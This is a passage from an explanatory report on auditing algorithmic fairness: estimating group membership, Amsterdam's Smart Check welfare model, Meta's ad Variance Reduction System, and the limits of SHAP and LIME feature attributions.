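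Real errors are less extreme, but they do depend on the outcome. In North Carolina, mixing up the labels would by itself have reduced the Black-white gap from $2.66 to $1.71, but Xin and colleagues measured a gap of $3.42 with estimated race. Address affects both the label and the quote, so white residents of largely Black areas tend to be labeled Black and get high quotes, while Black residents of white areas tend to be labeled white and get low ones. An auditor with only the estimated labels would have overstated the gap by almost 30% without being able to tell.

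Analysts can weight each person by their probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning them to one. The applicant in the surname example would count two-thirds toward the Black average and one-third toward the white average. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that this weighting is biased too, if race is still related to the outcome among people with the same name and location. Its correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. That may be reasonable for an algorithm that never sees names, but it would fail for a recruiter who reacts to them, which is one of the things an audit ought to catch.

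A more accurate labelling method may not help much either. *STRATA* (2025), which presents a newer model for fair-lending work, accepts this point and argues for reducing the specific errors that label minority people as members of the majority. An auditor working with estimated labels is safest reporting the range of gaps consistent with the data, but a range that runs from "no problem" to "serious problem" will not help anyone decide whether to release a model.

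### Asking people, or asking an outsider

In a survey, people state their own group, so the team doesn't have to guess it, but differences between those who reply and those who don't can skew the results. LinkedIn tried to correct for this by adjusting for how likely each kind of member was to answer. The corrected results got the direction of the gap right but not its size, and the team would have had to redo the adjustment for every system it tested. US lenders also face a legal limit, since they may ask applicants about their group only under one of the exceptions in Regulation B.

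A company can also involve a trusted third party, so that it doesn't hold the sensitive labels alongside everything else it knows about a person. Airbnb uses an outside organisation to help measure differences in how often guests' bookings are accepted, and a third party estimates the guests' race. Meta uses outside facilitators in measuring its ad delivery. The company has to pay the third party and send it some data, and the results still depend on how the third party got its labels. In Europe, the fourth condition in Article 4a seems to rule out passing special-category data to an outside auditor.

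Lighthouse Reports faced a similar problem when it wanted to audit Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, because the GDPR barred the city from sharing data on the real applicants it had scored. The journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it on the data and returned only the totals. This required no special software, but the city had to be willing to run tests that might embarrass it, and the journalists had to trust officials to run them properly.

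### Measuring under encryption

LinkedIn's system needs less trust. It splits the data between two of the company's own teams. The responsible-AI team has the race probabilities, which come from BISG and the survey, and the product team has the model's scores and their outcomes. The calculation has four steps:

1. Each team scrambles its list of member IDs with a secret key, and the other team scrambles the list again with its own key. The order of the keys makes no difference, so a member's ID comes out the same on both lists, and the teams can match records without seeing whose they are.
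2. The product team encrypts its test results in a form that the responsible-AI team can add and multiply but cannot read.
3. The responsible-AI team weights each result by the member's race probabilities and adds up the results for each group.
4. The product team decrypts the totals, and both teams delete the data on individuals.

As extra protection, the software randomly changes 5.26% of the survey answers before the calculation, so nobody who reconstructs an answer can be certain the member gave it. This is a form of differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of noise to hide any one person's contribution.

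Osoba and colleagues report that testing and debugging cost at least ten times as much as for comparable software run by one party. To get enough neighbouring pairs of each kind for a test of one ranking system, they merged the six census categories into two, one for Black, Hispanic and Native American members and one for everybody else. This lost detail, so a system that ranked Black members too low and Hispanic members too high could pass the test.

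LinkedIn found no statistically significant disparity in either of the two systems it describes. I would be a mistake to read much into that.

Members whose names and addresses reveal little about their group count almost equally towards every group, which pulls the measured gaps towards zero. Encryption protects the group labels but doesn't correct BISG's mistakes, and the margins of error account for sampling variation but not for those mistakes. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' margins of error don't overlap, which is stricter than the usual test for a difference.

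### Small groups need a lot of applicants

Even perfect labels leave the problem of chance. A standard formula gives the number of people a team needs in each of two groups of equal size:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the approval rate, d is the gap the team wants to detect, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For a 5-point gap near an approval rate of 50%, n is 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 1,600 people per group. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, the lender needs about 160,000 applicants to find 1,600 of its members. Comparing the group with everyone else takes about half as many applicants, or 80,000, because chance barely affects the approval rate of such a large comparison group. Many lenders see fewer than 80,000 applicants in a year.

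Wrong labels make this much worse. With the 80% accurate labels above, a 5-point gap between two groups of equal size shrinks to 3 points, and detecting it takes about 4,400 people per group. If a group is 1% of applicants, even a low error rate among everyone else can result in more wrongly labeled people than real members. Suppose a method finds 80% of the group and wrongly adds 2% of other people. Out of 10,000 applicants, it labels 80 real members and 198 others, so 71% of the people with the label don't belong to the group. A real gap of 5 points would appear as about 1.4 points.

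### Should anyone collect these data?

Some people object to creating data on group membership at all. A file of people's race or religion is dangerous if it leaks, and a company or government could later use it for something other than fairness. Osoba and colleagues concede that the harm would fall hardest on the people the measurement is supposed to protect. They reply that bias goes undetected without measurement, and that a company can limit the danger by creating the data only when needed and deleting them afterwards.

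Any lender with names and addresses can estimate race from public tables, so refusing to measure disparities doesn't remove the means to discriminate. This argument is weaker for religion or sexual orientation, because no such tables exist and recording that information would create a new risk.

Consent is a harder problem, because LinkedIn estimates a member's race even if they ignore the survey. The company says it never assigns anyone to a single category or stores the estimates, which limits the possible harm, but the member still hasn't agreed to the estimate.

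The categories also come from outside the team. The six that LinkedIn uses come from a 1997 federal standard with no separate category for people of Middle Eastern descent, who had to choose a label that might not fit. A 2024 revision adds one, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt the revision. Defenders of the categories argue that even if race is a social invention, the inequality built on it is real, and that a widely shared standard at least lets people compare results.

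Europe has no such standard. Migration status, religion, Roma descent and African descent matter to different degrees in different countries. Osoba and colleagues doubt that a measurement is very useful when the people involved don't agree on the groups. A Dutch bank that meets all six conditions in Article 4a would still have to decide which ethnic groups to compare.

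## Does a fairness fix that passes testing hold up in use?

Once a team has picked a fairness metric and a way to measure it, it tries to shrink the gap between groups. Engineers call any change made for this purpose a mitigation, whether it alters the data, the training or the threshold. They usually test it on stored records before release, but the improvement can disappear in live use. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists the code, several versions of the model and results for each group.

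### Amsterdam's welfare model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, call the applicant in or visit their home unannounced. Payments can stall in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more faulty applications, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

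According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The features did not include gender, nationality or age, and the city chose a type of model whose workings its staff could understand. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

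The original model produced these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Metric | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

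The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of the metrics, but Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate (100% minus precision).

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because a city only needs to investigate the people it flagged and count everyone else. To calculate a false positive rate, it would also have to find out how many of the people it left alone had done nothing wrong.

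The drawback is that a group with more faulty applications has fewer innocent people to flag wrongly, which makes the model look better than it is. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would meet the city's definition exactly, but it would be flagging 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and only 28% of the Dutch ones.

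### The reweighting

Before letting the model affect anyone's benefits, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that, unlike the model, they wrongly investigated women and Dutch nationals more often.

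To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training records, so that some counted for more than others. The usual formula for a record's weight is:

weight = (group's share of all records × label's share of all records) ÷ (share of records with both that group and that label)

With invented figures for 1,000 records, it works like this:

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
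|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 280 | 1.11 | 312 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 320 | 0.90 | 288 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 0.87 | 208 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 160 | 1.20 | 192 |

Before weighting, 47% of the Western records and 60% of the non-Western ones are investigation-worthy. After weighting, the share is 52% for both, so an algorithm trained on the weighted records is less likely to treat features correlated with nationality as signs of a faulty application. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

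In testing, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. The model also exceeded caseworkers' accuracy by 20% in the city's internal tests. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

But reweighting substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting made that worse too. The city did not know this because its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

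Reducing bias on one definition does not always increase it on another, although Lighthouse Reports claims that it does and presents these side effects as unavoidable. When base rates differ, a model that makes mistakes cannot be equal on every metric, but it can get closer to equality on several at once. Take 1,000 applicants from each group, with the base rates of 60% and 47% from above. Suppose a more accurate model correctly flags 400 non-Dutch and 300 Dutch applicants, and wrongly flags 100 and 90. All four gaps in the earlier table would shrink. For example, the false positive rates would be 25% and 17%, and the false discovery rates 20% and 23%. There is also no theorem that helping migrants must hurt parents. The side effects came from this particular fix, and a team that had looked for them could have tried another.

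### The live pilot

The city then piloted the reweighted model on real applications. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but began in April according to Openresearch.amsterdam, a site that publishes research about the city.

In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps were the reverse of the first model's and matched the caseworkers' pattern, though nobody has established why. The model also sent more people to investigators and was barely better than the old process at picking out applications that deserved investigation.

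The gaps are less certain than they look. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men (a 22% difference), chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in six. The city's final evaluation, as Openresearch.amsterdam summarises it, found the bias analysis inconclusive. It also found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, which contradicts Lighthouse Reports. The journalists' figures came from tests that city staff ran for them, and the staff could not fully reproduce the city's own earlier results. The accounts disagree about the model's effect on efficiency, but they agree that the city could not show it was free of discrimination.

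That was enough for Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, to stop the pilot. He told the council of his decision in late November 2023, and the council agreed the following April. Another Lighthouse Reports page gives the fall of 2024 as the date the city shelved the project, but this is almost certainly an error, since the organisation's methodology, the Pulitzer Center article and Openresearch.amsterdam all give November 2023.

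### Why a test result may not carry over

The simplest explanation is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it processes in use. In Amsterdam the difference was large from the start, because over half of the training cases deserved investigation. Suppose the share was exactly half and the scores were calibrated. A score of 0.56 would then mean a 56% chance that an application deserved investigation, or odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of live applications deserve it, the odds for an applicant with the same features fall to 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.1 to 1, which is a chance of roughly 9%. To flag only people with an actual chance of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

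This calculation is rough because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, not the true rate. But it fits Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold, which would have been easy to raise, was too low. That would explain the extra investigations.

The change in bias is harder to explain, but a shift in who applies can create a gap between groups even when the model stays the same. For example, a model might wrongly flag 30% of people with several registered addresses and 10% of everyone else. In the test data, a quarter of men and a quarter of women have several addresses, so the model wrongly flags 15% of each. In the live data, 40% of women and 20% of men have several addresses, so the same model wrongly flags 18% of women and 14% of men.

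*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, published in Nature Medicine in 2024, tested whether fairness corrections still work on images from other hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained models to find disease in chest X-rays and other medical images, and corrected them so that error rates were similar across groups defined by race, sex and age. The corrections worked on new images from the source of the training data. On images from other hospitals, the gaps often came back, and the model that had been fairest on the original source's images was frequently no longer the fairest. Models that encoded less information about patients' race, sex or age tended to stay fairer on these images. A hospital that buys a model therefore still has to test its fairness on the hospital's own images, even if the model passed the supplier's test.

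Amsterdam's training data had another weakness, which statisticians call selective labels. The city knew whether an application was faulty only if it had investigated the applicant, and caseworkers had not picked those people at random. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each include 100 with faulty applications. Caseworkers investigate 200 people in group A, often on thin suspicion, and find 60 faulty applications. In group B they investigate only the 80 most suspicious cases and find 48. In the records, 30% of investigated people in group A had faulty applications, against 60% in group B. A model trained on these records will tend to treat group B as riskier, although both groups have the same rate of faulty applications and caseworkers were harder on group A. Reweighting can balance the records, but it cannot show which of the uninvestigated applications were faulty.

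Lenders learn the outcome only for people they approved, so they can count the defaulters they missed but cannot directly measure the false positive rate, which is the share of people who would have repaid but were rejected.

The direct remedy is to act on a random sample of cases regardless of score. A lender can approve a few applicants it would normally refuse and accept some losses. A welfare office would have to carry out bank checks and home visits on people nobody suspects. Amsterdam visited every applicant at home until 2007, and Smart Check was supposed to move the city further from that practice.

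Even when a label exists, it may be a matter of opinion. The city admitted that staff could interpret "investigation-worthy" in different ways. If investigators overlook a missing document for a Dutch applicant but count it against a migrant, the records will show that the model flagged the migrant correctly. Suppose the model flags 100 migrants and investigators confirm 60, but 10 of those confirmations rest on minor faults they would have overlooked in a Dutch applicant. The test will show 40 wrongful flags when there were actually 50, and no fairness metric calculated from the same labels will reveal the difference.

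Subjective labels can also make a gap appear or disappear after release. Investigators knew that their answers in the earlier test would not affect anyone, but that their answers in the pilot would. If that made them stricter with some applicants or more lenient with others, the measured bias would have changed even if the model had not.

A model's decisions can end up in its own future training data. Suppose one application in ten is faulty in each of two neighbourhoods, and investigators check 200 people in one and 100 in the other. They find 20 faulty applications in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second. A system that learns from the number of cases found will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky and send twice as many investigators there, who will again find twice as many cases. Dividing the cases found by the number of people checked would show that the rates are equal,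 but only as long as investigators keep checking both neighbourhoods.

Amnesty International describes such a feedback loop in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The algorithm adjusted itself based on experience, without meaningful human oversight, and flagged non-Dutch nationals more and more often. Smart Check did not run long enough for this to happen.

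### A correction that keeps running

Amsterdam corrected its model once, before release, whereas Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) measures and corrects an advert's audience while the advert is running. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, accusing it of housing discrimination, partly because its algorithms showed housing adverts to some groups more than others within the audience an advertiser had chosen. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled, agreeing to build VRS and pay a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case.

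Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. Meta compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advert on Meta, with frequent users counting for more. The actual audience is made up of the people who have been seeing this particular advert. The difference between them, which Meta calls variance, is:

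variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 60% of showings have gone to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move a tenth of all showings from women to men. Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which users report, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and ZIP codes with BISG.

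Every time an advert could appear on someone's screen, it competes in an auction in which its value is:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the person acts on it + quality score

VRS multiplies an advert's bid. Suppose an advert has a bid of 2, a 3% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07, so it would lose to a rival with a total value of 0.08. Multiplying the bid by 1.5 raises the total value to 0.10, and the advert wins. A machine-learning component raises or lowers the bid using the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's recorded sex or race. The cycle repeats for as long as the advert runs.

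Meta launched VRS for US housing adverts in January 2023 and extended it to employment and credit adverts that October, Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, reports. The settlement set targets for housing only, in stages that rose through 2023. Each target is a share of adverts, which the agreement calls coverage, whose variance must be at or below a limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024:

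| Variance limit | Target, adverts with at least 300 showings | Achieved | Target, adverts with more than 1,000 showings | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

More than a year after launch, Meta beat every target. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays with the government's consent, recalculated the figures and got the same answers. But it started from totals Meta supplied, and it tested the underlying process only on artificial data. In those tests, the results changed with the probability threshold Meta uses to assign someone to a racial group, so they reflect some of BISG's errors.

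Imana and colleagues provide better evidence, because they bought adverts like any other customer. They ran each advert twice, once declared as a housing advert, which switches VRS on, and once undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing adverts, so they advertised other products, such as golf and hair care, and two universities. Each advert had a budget of $20 and ran for a day. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without VRS, and VRS brought it below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was already under 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without VRS, so there was less to correct.

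The shift in who saw the adverts was real, but these figures probably make VRS look a little better than it was. Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's data on the eligible audience, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the adverts that ran under VRS, and each advert's audience was likely to be close to that average.

With VRS on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six cases, both of the groups compared saw less of the hair-product advert. This is known as levelling down, where a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advert's budget between groups, and reached more people in every group for less money than VRS did. The extra cost therefore comes from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

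Some of the weaknesses are in the settlement's definitions. Variance counts showings, not people, so an advert that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. Coverage gives an advert with a thousand showings the same weight as one with a million. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues estimated that a company could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the largest 19% of adverts, which accounted for 79% of all showings. They found no evidence that Meta does this, but they could not rule it out from the published figures.

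VRS also covers only sex and race, one at a time. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, notes that it doesn't protect against discrimination based on disability, national origin or a combination of characteristics, such as race and sex for Black women. It also seems to work less well where no court oversees it. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product advert as a housing advert, 43–44% of its showings went to Black users. When they declared it as an employment or credit advert, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no correction. The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, and its targets bind Meta only while it lasts.

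Amsterdam could not easily have copied this approach. Meta's target depends on who saw an advert, which the company knows at once without having to judge whether each viewer deserved to see it, and VRS starts to take effect within hours. Amsterdam had to investigate someone to find out whether a flag was wrong, and it had only 1,600 applications over a summer. Correcting its model as results came in would also have meant tightening or loosening scrutiny of people according to their nationality, which is much harder to defend than changing a bid for advertising space.

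### Build it better, or don't build it

Several people who worked on Smart Check thought it deserved more time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, suggested another 12 months of testing. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, points out that stopping was also a decision, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, told the Pulitzer Center article's reporters that he doesn't see why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people. He thinks any solution will take trial and error.

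At the same pace, a year-long pilot would have brought in about 6,400 applications. That would have been just enough to detect the gap reliably if the true rates of wrongful flags were 10% for men and 12.2% for women. Over that year, the model would have wrongly flagged about 700 people. The sample would have been far too small to check the smaller groups that worried Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city. He warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing.

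De Zwart's main objection was that the city had used every tool of responsible AI on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea", because past behaviour is not a legitimate basis for judging what a citizen will do. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, had reached a similar conclusion in March 2022. It argued that scoring everyone was out of proportion to the problem because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city took some of its advice, including dropping age from the model, but went ahead. However, Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, provided the model avoids protected characteristics.

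These positions rest on different comparisons. A slightly less biased model is an improvement over biased caseworkers, so the case for another year of work is reasonable. But if the alternative is not profiling applicants at all, the model's benefits have to justify every wrongful investigation. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to look for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It would also suffer from distribution shift and selective labels, but the people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

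Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says it will not use AI to assess applicants again. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. It also promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

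## Do explanations describe what the model did?

Amsterdam chose a type of model that its own staff could follow. Many organisations instead use models that have hundreds of inputs and are too complex to trace by hand, then run separate software to find out which inputs mattered in a particular case. Most of this software does feature attribution, which means it gives each input a share of the credit for the model's output. These shares depend on choices that the model does not determine, such as whom to compare an applicant with, even though they look like measurements. The two most widely used methods are LIME and SHAP.

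### LIME fits a simple model around one case

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain one applicant's estimate, the software takes four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record.
2. It runs the lender's model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the applicant.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results.

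The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. If the estimated risk of default falls by two percentage points for each extra thousand of income, income gets a coefficient of −2.

The user chooses how widely to spread the copies, and this can change the explanation. Suppose the lender's model lowers its risk estimate by two points for each extra thousand of income up to 45,000, and income above that has no effect. For an applicant who earns 40,000, copies within 4,000 of that figure give a coefficient of −2. Copies spread evenly from 20,000 to 60,000, with equal weights, give about −1.4, because some of them have incomes above 45,000. Veiber and colleagues found a related limit at their industrial partner, where simple stand-in models could explain only the cases in which they made the same prediction as the real model.

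### SHAP divides the credit

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for a given applicant and its average output for a reference group.

In principle, the calculation starts from the reference group and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the output. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order. In the notation of Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, slightly simplified, input j receives:

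φ(j) = the sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

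The shares always add up to the full difference. Two inputs that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares, and an input that never changes v gets nothing. These guarantees are a large part of SHAP's appeal, but they don't make a share easy to interpret. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), from the US non-profit research centre FinRegLab, gives the example of late mortgage payments that signal more risk when the mortgage is large. In an extreme version, a model adds 12 points of risk if an applicant has both late payments and a large mortgage, and nothing otherwise. When such an applicant is compared with people who have neither, SHAP gives each factor 6 points. But if the applicant had the same mortgage and no late payments, their risk would fall by all 12 points.

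### Compared with whom?

A lender might use a model simple enough to check by hand. The model adds 2 points for every thousand of income and subtracts 3 for every percentage point of debt ratio, and the lender refuses applicants with low scores. An applicant with an income of 40 thousand and a debt ratio of 35% scores 2 × 40 − 3 × 35 = −25.

In a linear model the order of switching makes no difference, so each input's share is its coefficient times the applicant's distance from the group average:

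| Reference group | Average income | Average debt ratio | Share for income | Share for debt ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50 | 30 | 2 × (40 − 50) = −20 | −3 × (35 − 30) = −15 | −35 |
| Approved applicants | 55 | 22 | 2 × (40 − 55) = −30 | −3 × (35 − 22) = −39 | −69 |

The main reason for the refusal is low income when the applicant is compared with all applicants, and high debt when they are compared with approved applicants. Both rows use the same model, applicant and arithmetic, and neither answer is wrong. The top row explains why this person scored below the typical applicant, and the bottom row explains how they differ from people who got a loan.

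US guidance on refusal letters accepts more than one comparison group, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully give the same person different main reasons. If the model had only two inputs, both would still appear in the letter, but when there are hundreds of inputs and room for about four reasons, changing the comparison group can drop a factor from the list. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes two ways of choosing the comparison group from applicants who passed and notes that neither follows from the Shapley rule, so someone at the lender has to choose.

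### Inputs that overlap

The formula also leaves open what "the others vary" means when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model uses income and ignores a column for tax paid, which tracks income perfectly. One version of SHAP fills in missing values to fit the known ones. Knowing the tax paid then reveals the income, so the tax column gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that this version can give large shares of the credit to completely irrelevant inputs. The other common version fills in missing values without regard to the known ones. It correctly gives the tax column no credit, but it does so by running the model on people who can't exist, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous tax bill.

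Splitting an input can change the ranking too. Late payments rank first if they account for 12 points of risk and low income accounts for 8. But if the lender records payments that are 30, 60 and 90 days late in separate columns, and each column gets 4 points, low income ranks first. Re-encoding a single input can also change how important it looks. In a lending example from *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), age looks less important when a 30-year-old applicant is recorded as "under 50" than when the exact age is used. A lender could therefore play down the role of age without changing its model.

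### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. By disagreement they meant that the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input counted for or against the outcome. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

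Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images. One of the tables contained data on defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Although there were only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in negatively correlated orders for some defendants. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP produced very similar explanations when they scored large patches, but some methods that scored single pixels produced explanations with almost nothing in common.

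Part of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Two of the six, Gradient and SmoothGrad, measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. Another two, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, also take into account the input's value or its distance from a reference point. Methods consistently agreed within each pair but mostly disagreed across pairs. In the linear loan score, two methods can rank the inputs differently and both describe the model correctly. A small-change method always ranks debt first, because the score changes by 3 for each unit of debt and by 2 for each unit of income, while SHAP ranks income first when the reference group is all applicants.

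But people who use these methods rarely choose between conflicting explanations by asking which question they need answered. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP about two-thirds of the time when it was an option. The reasons they gave for their choices included a method's theory or publication date, a match with their own intuition, and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Relying on intuition is especially worrying because an explanation that matches expectations will not reveal that the model has learned something unexpected.

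The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. It is based on only 14 people, those who said they encountered the problem in their daily work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate.

One response is to train models so that explanation methods agree about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This could spare a company from defending two conflicting explanations, but explanations can be misleading even when they agree.

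### Testing the explanations

Two of the 14 suggested measuring accuracy, but that is also difficult. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves for a particular input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that accepted tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

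Suppose a model estimates an 80% risk of default for anyone with a past bankruptcy, heavy debts, or both, and adds 10 points for a recent change of address. An applicant with all three gets 90%. One explanation of that estimate names only the bankruptcy, and another names only the change of address.

An explanation scores better on a test called sufficiency if the estimate falls less when only the factor it names is kept. The estimate falls from 90% to 80% with only the bankruptcy and to 10% with only the change of address, so the bankruptcy scores much better. On comprehensiveness, an explanation scores better if the estimate falls more when the factor it names is removed. The estimate stays at 90% without the bankruptcy, because the debts are enough on their own, but falls to 80% without the change of address, so the change of address scores better.

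Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves a lot for a team to decide. The team has to settle what the explanation is meant to tell people about the model, pick comparisons that can test this, and choose a way to combine the results. They say the team has to justify those choices by what the explanation is for. They applied this to a US bank's proposed procedure for picking refusal reasons with Shapley values, and found that the setting justified some of the bank's choices but left others open. An auditor can at least ask the bank to defend each choice, but engineers still don't get a single accuracy score to put in a test suite.

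### What an attribution cannot tell you

A refused applicant might take "income: 10 points of extra risk" to mean that a higher income would help. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this inference can be no better than guessing.

SHAP can give the same explanation for two models that respond differently to a change in income. For example, two models that use only income might both estimate a 30% risk for someone earning 40,000 and an average risk of 20% across the reference group. SHAP would then attribute 10 percentage points to income in both. If risk falls steadily as income rises in the first model, but climbs to 33% at 45,000 before falling in the second, a raise to 44,000 would lower the applicant's estimated risk under the first model and increase it under the second.

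The theorem covers any method with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. The shares must add up to the difference from the reference average, and when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's share must depend only on its own effect. Suppose an engineer uses such a method to decide between two possible behaviours near an applicant, such as whether risk rises or falls with income. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of detecting the one, and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising the other. Then:

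specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

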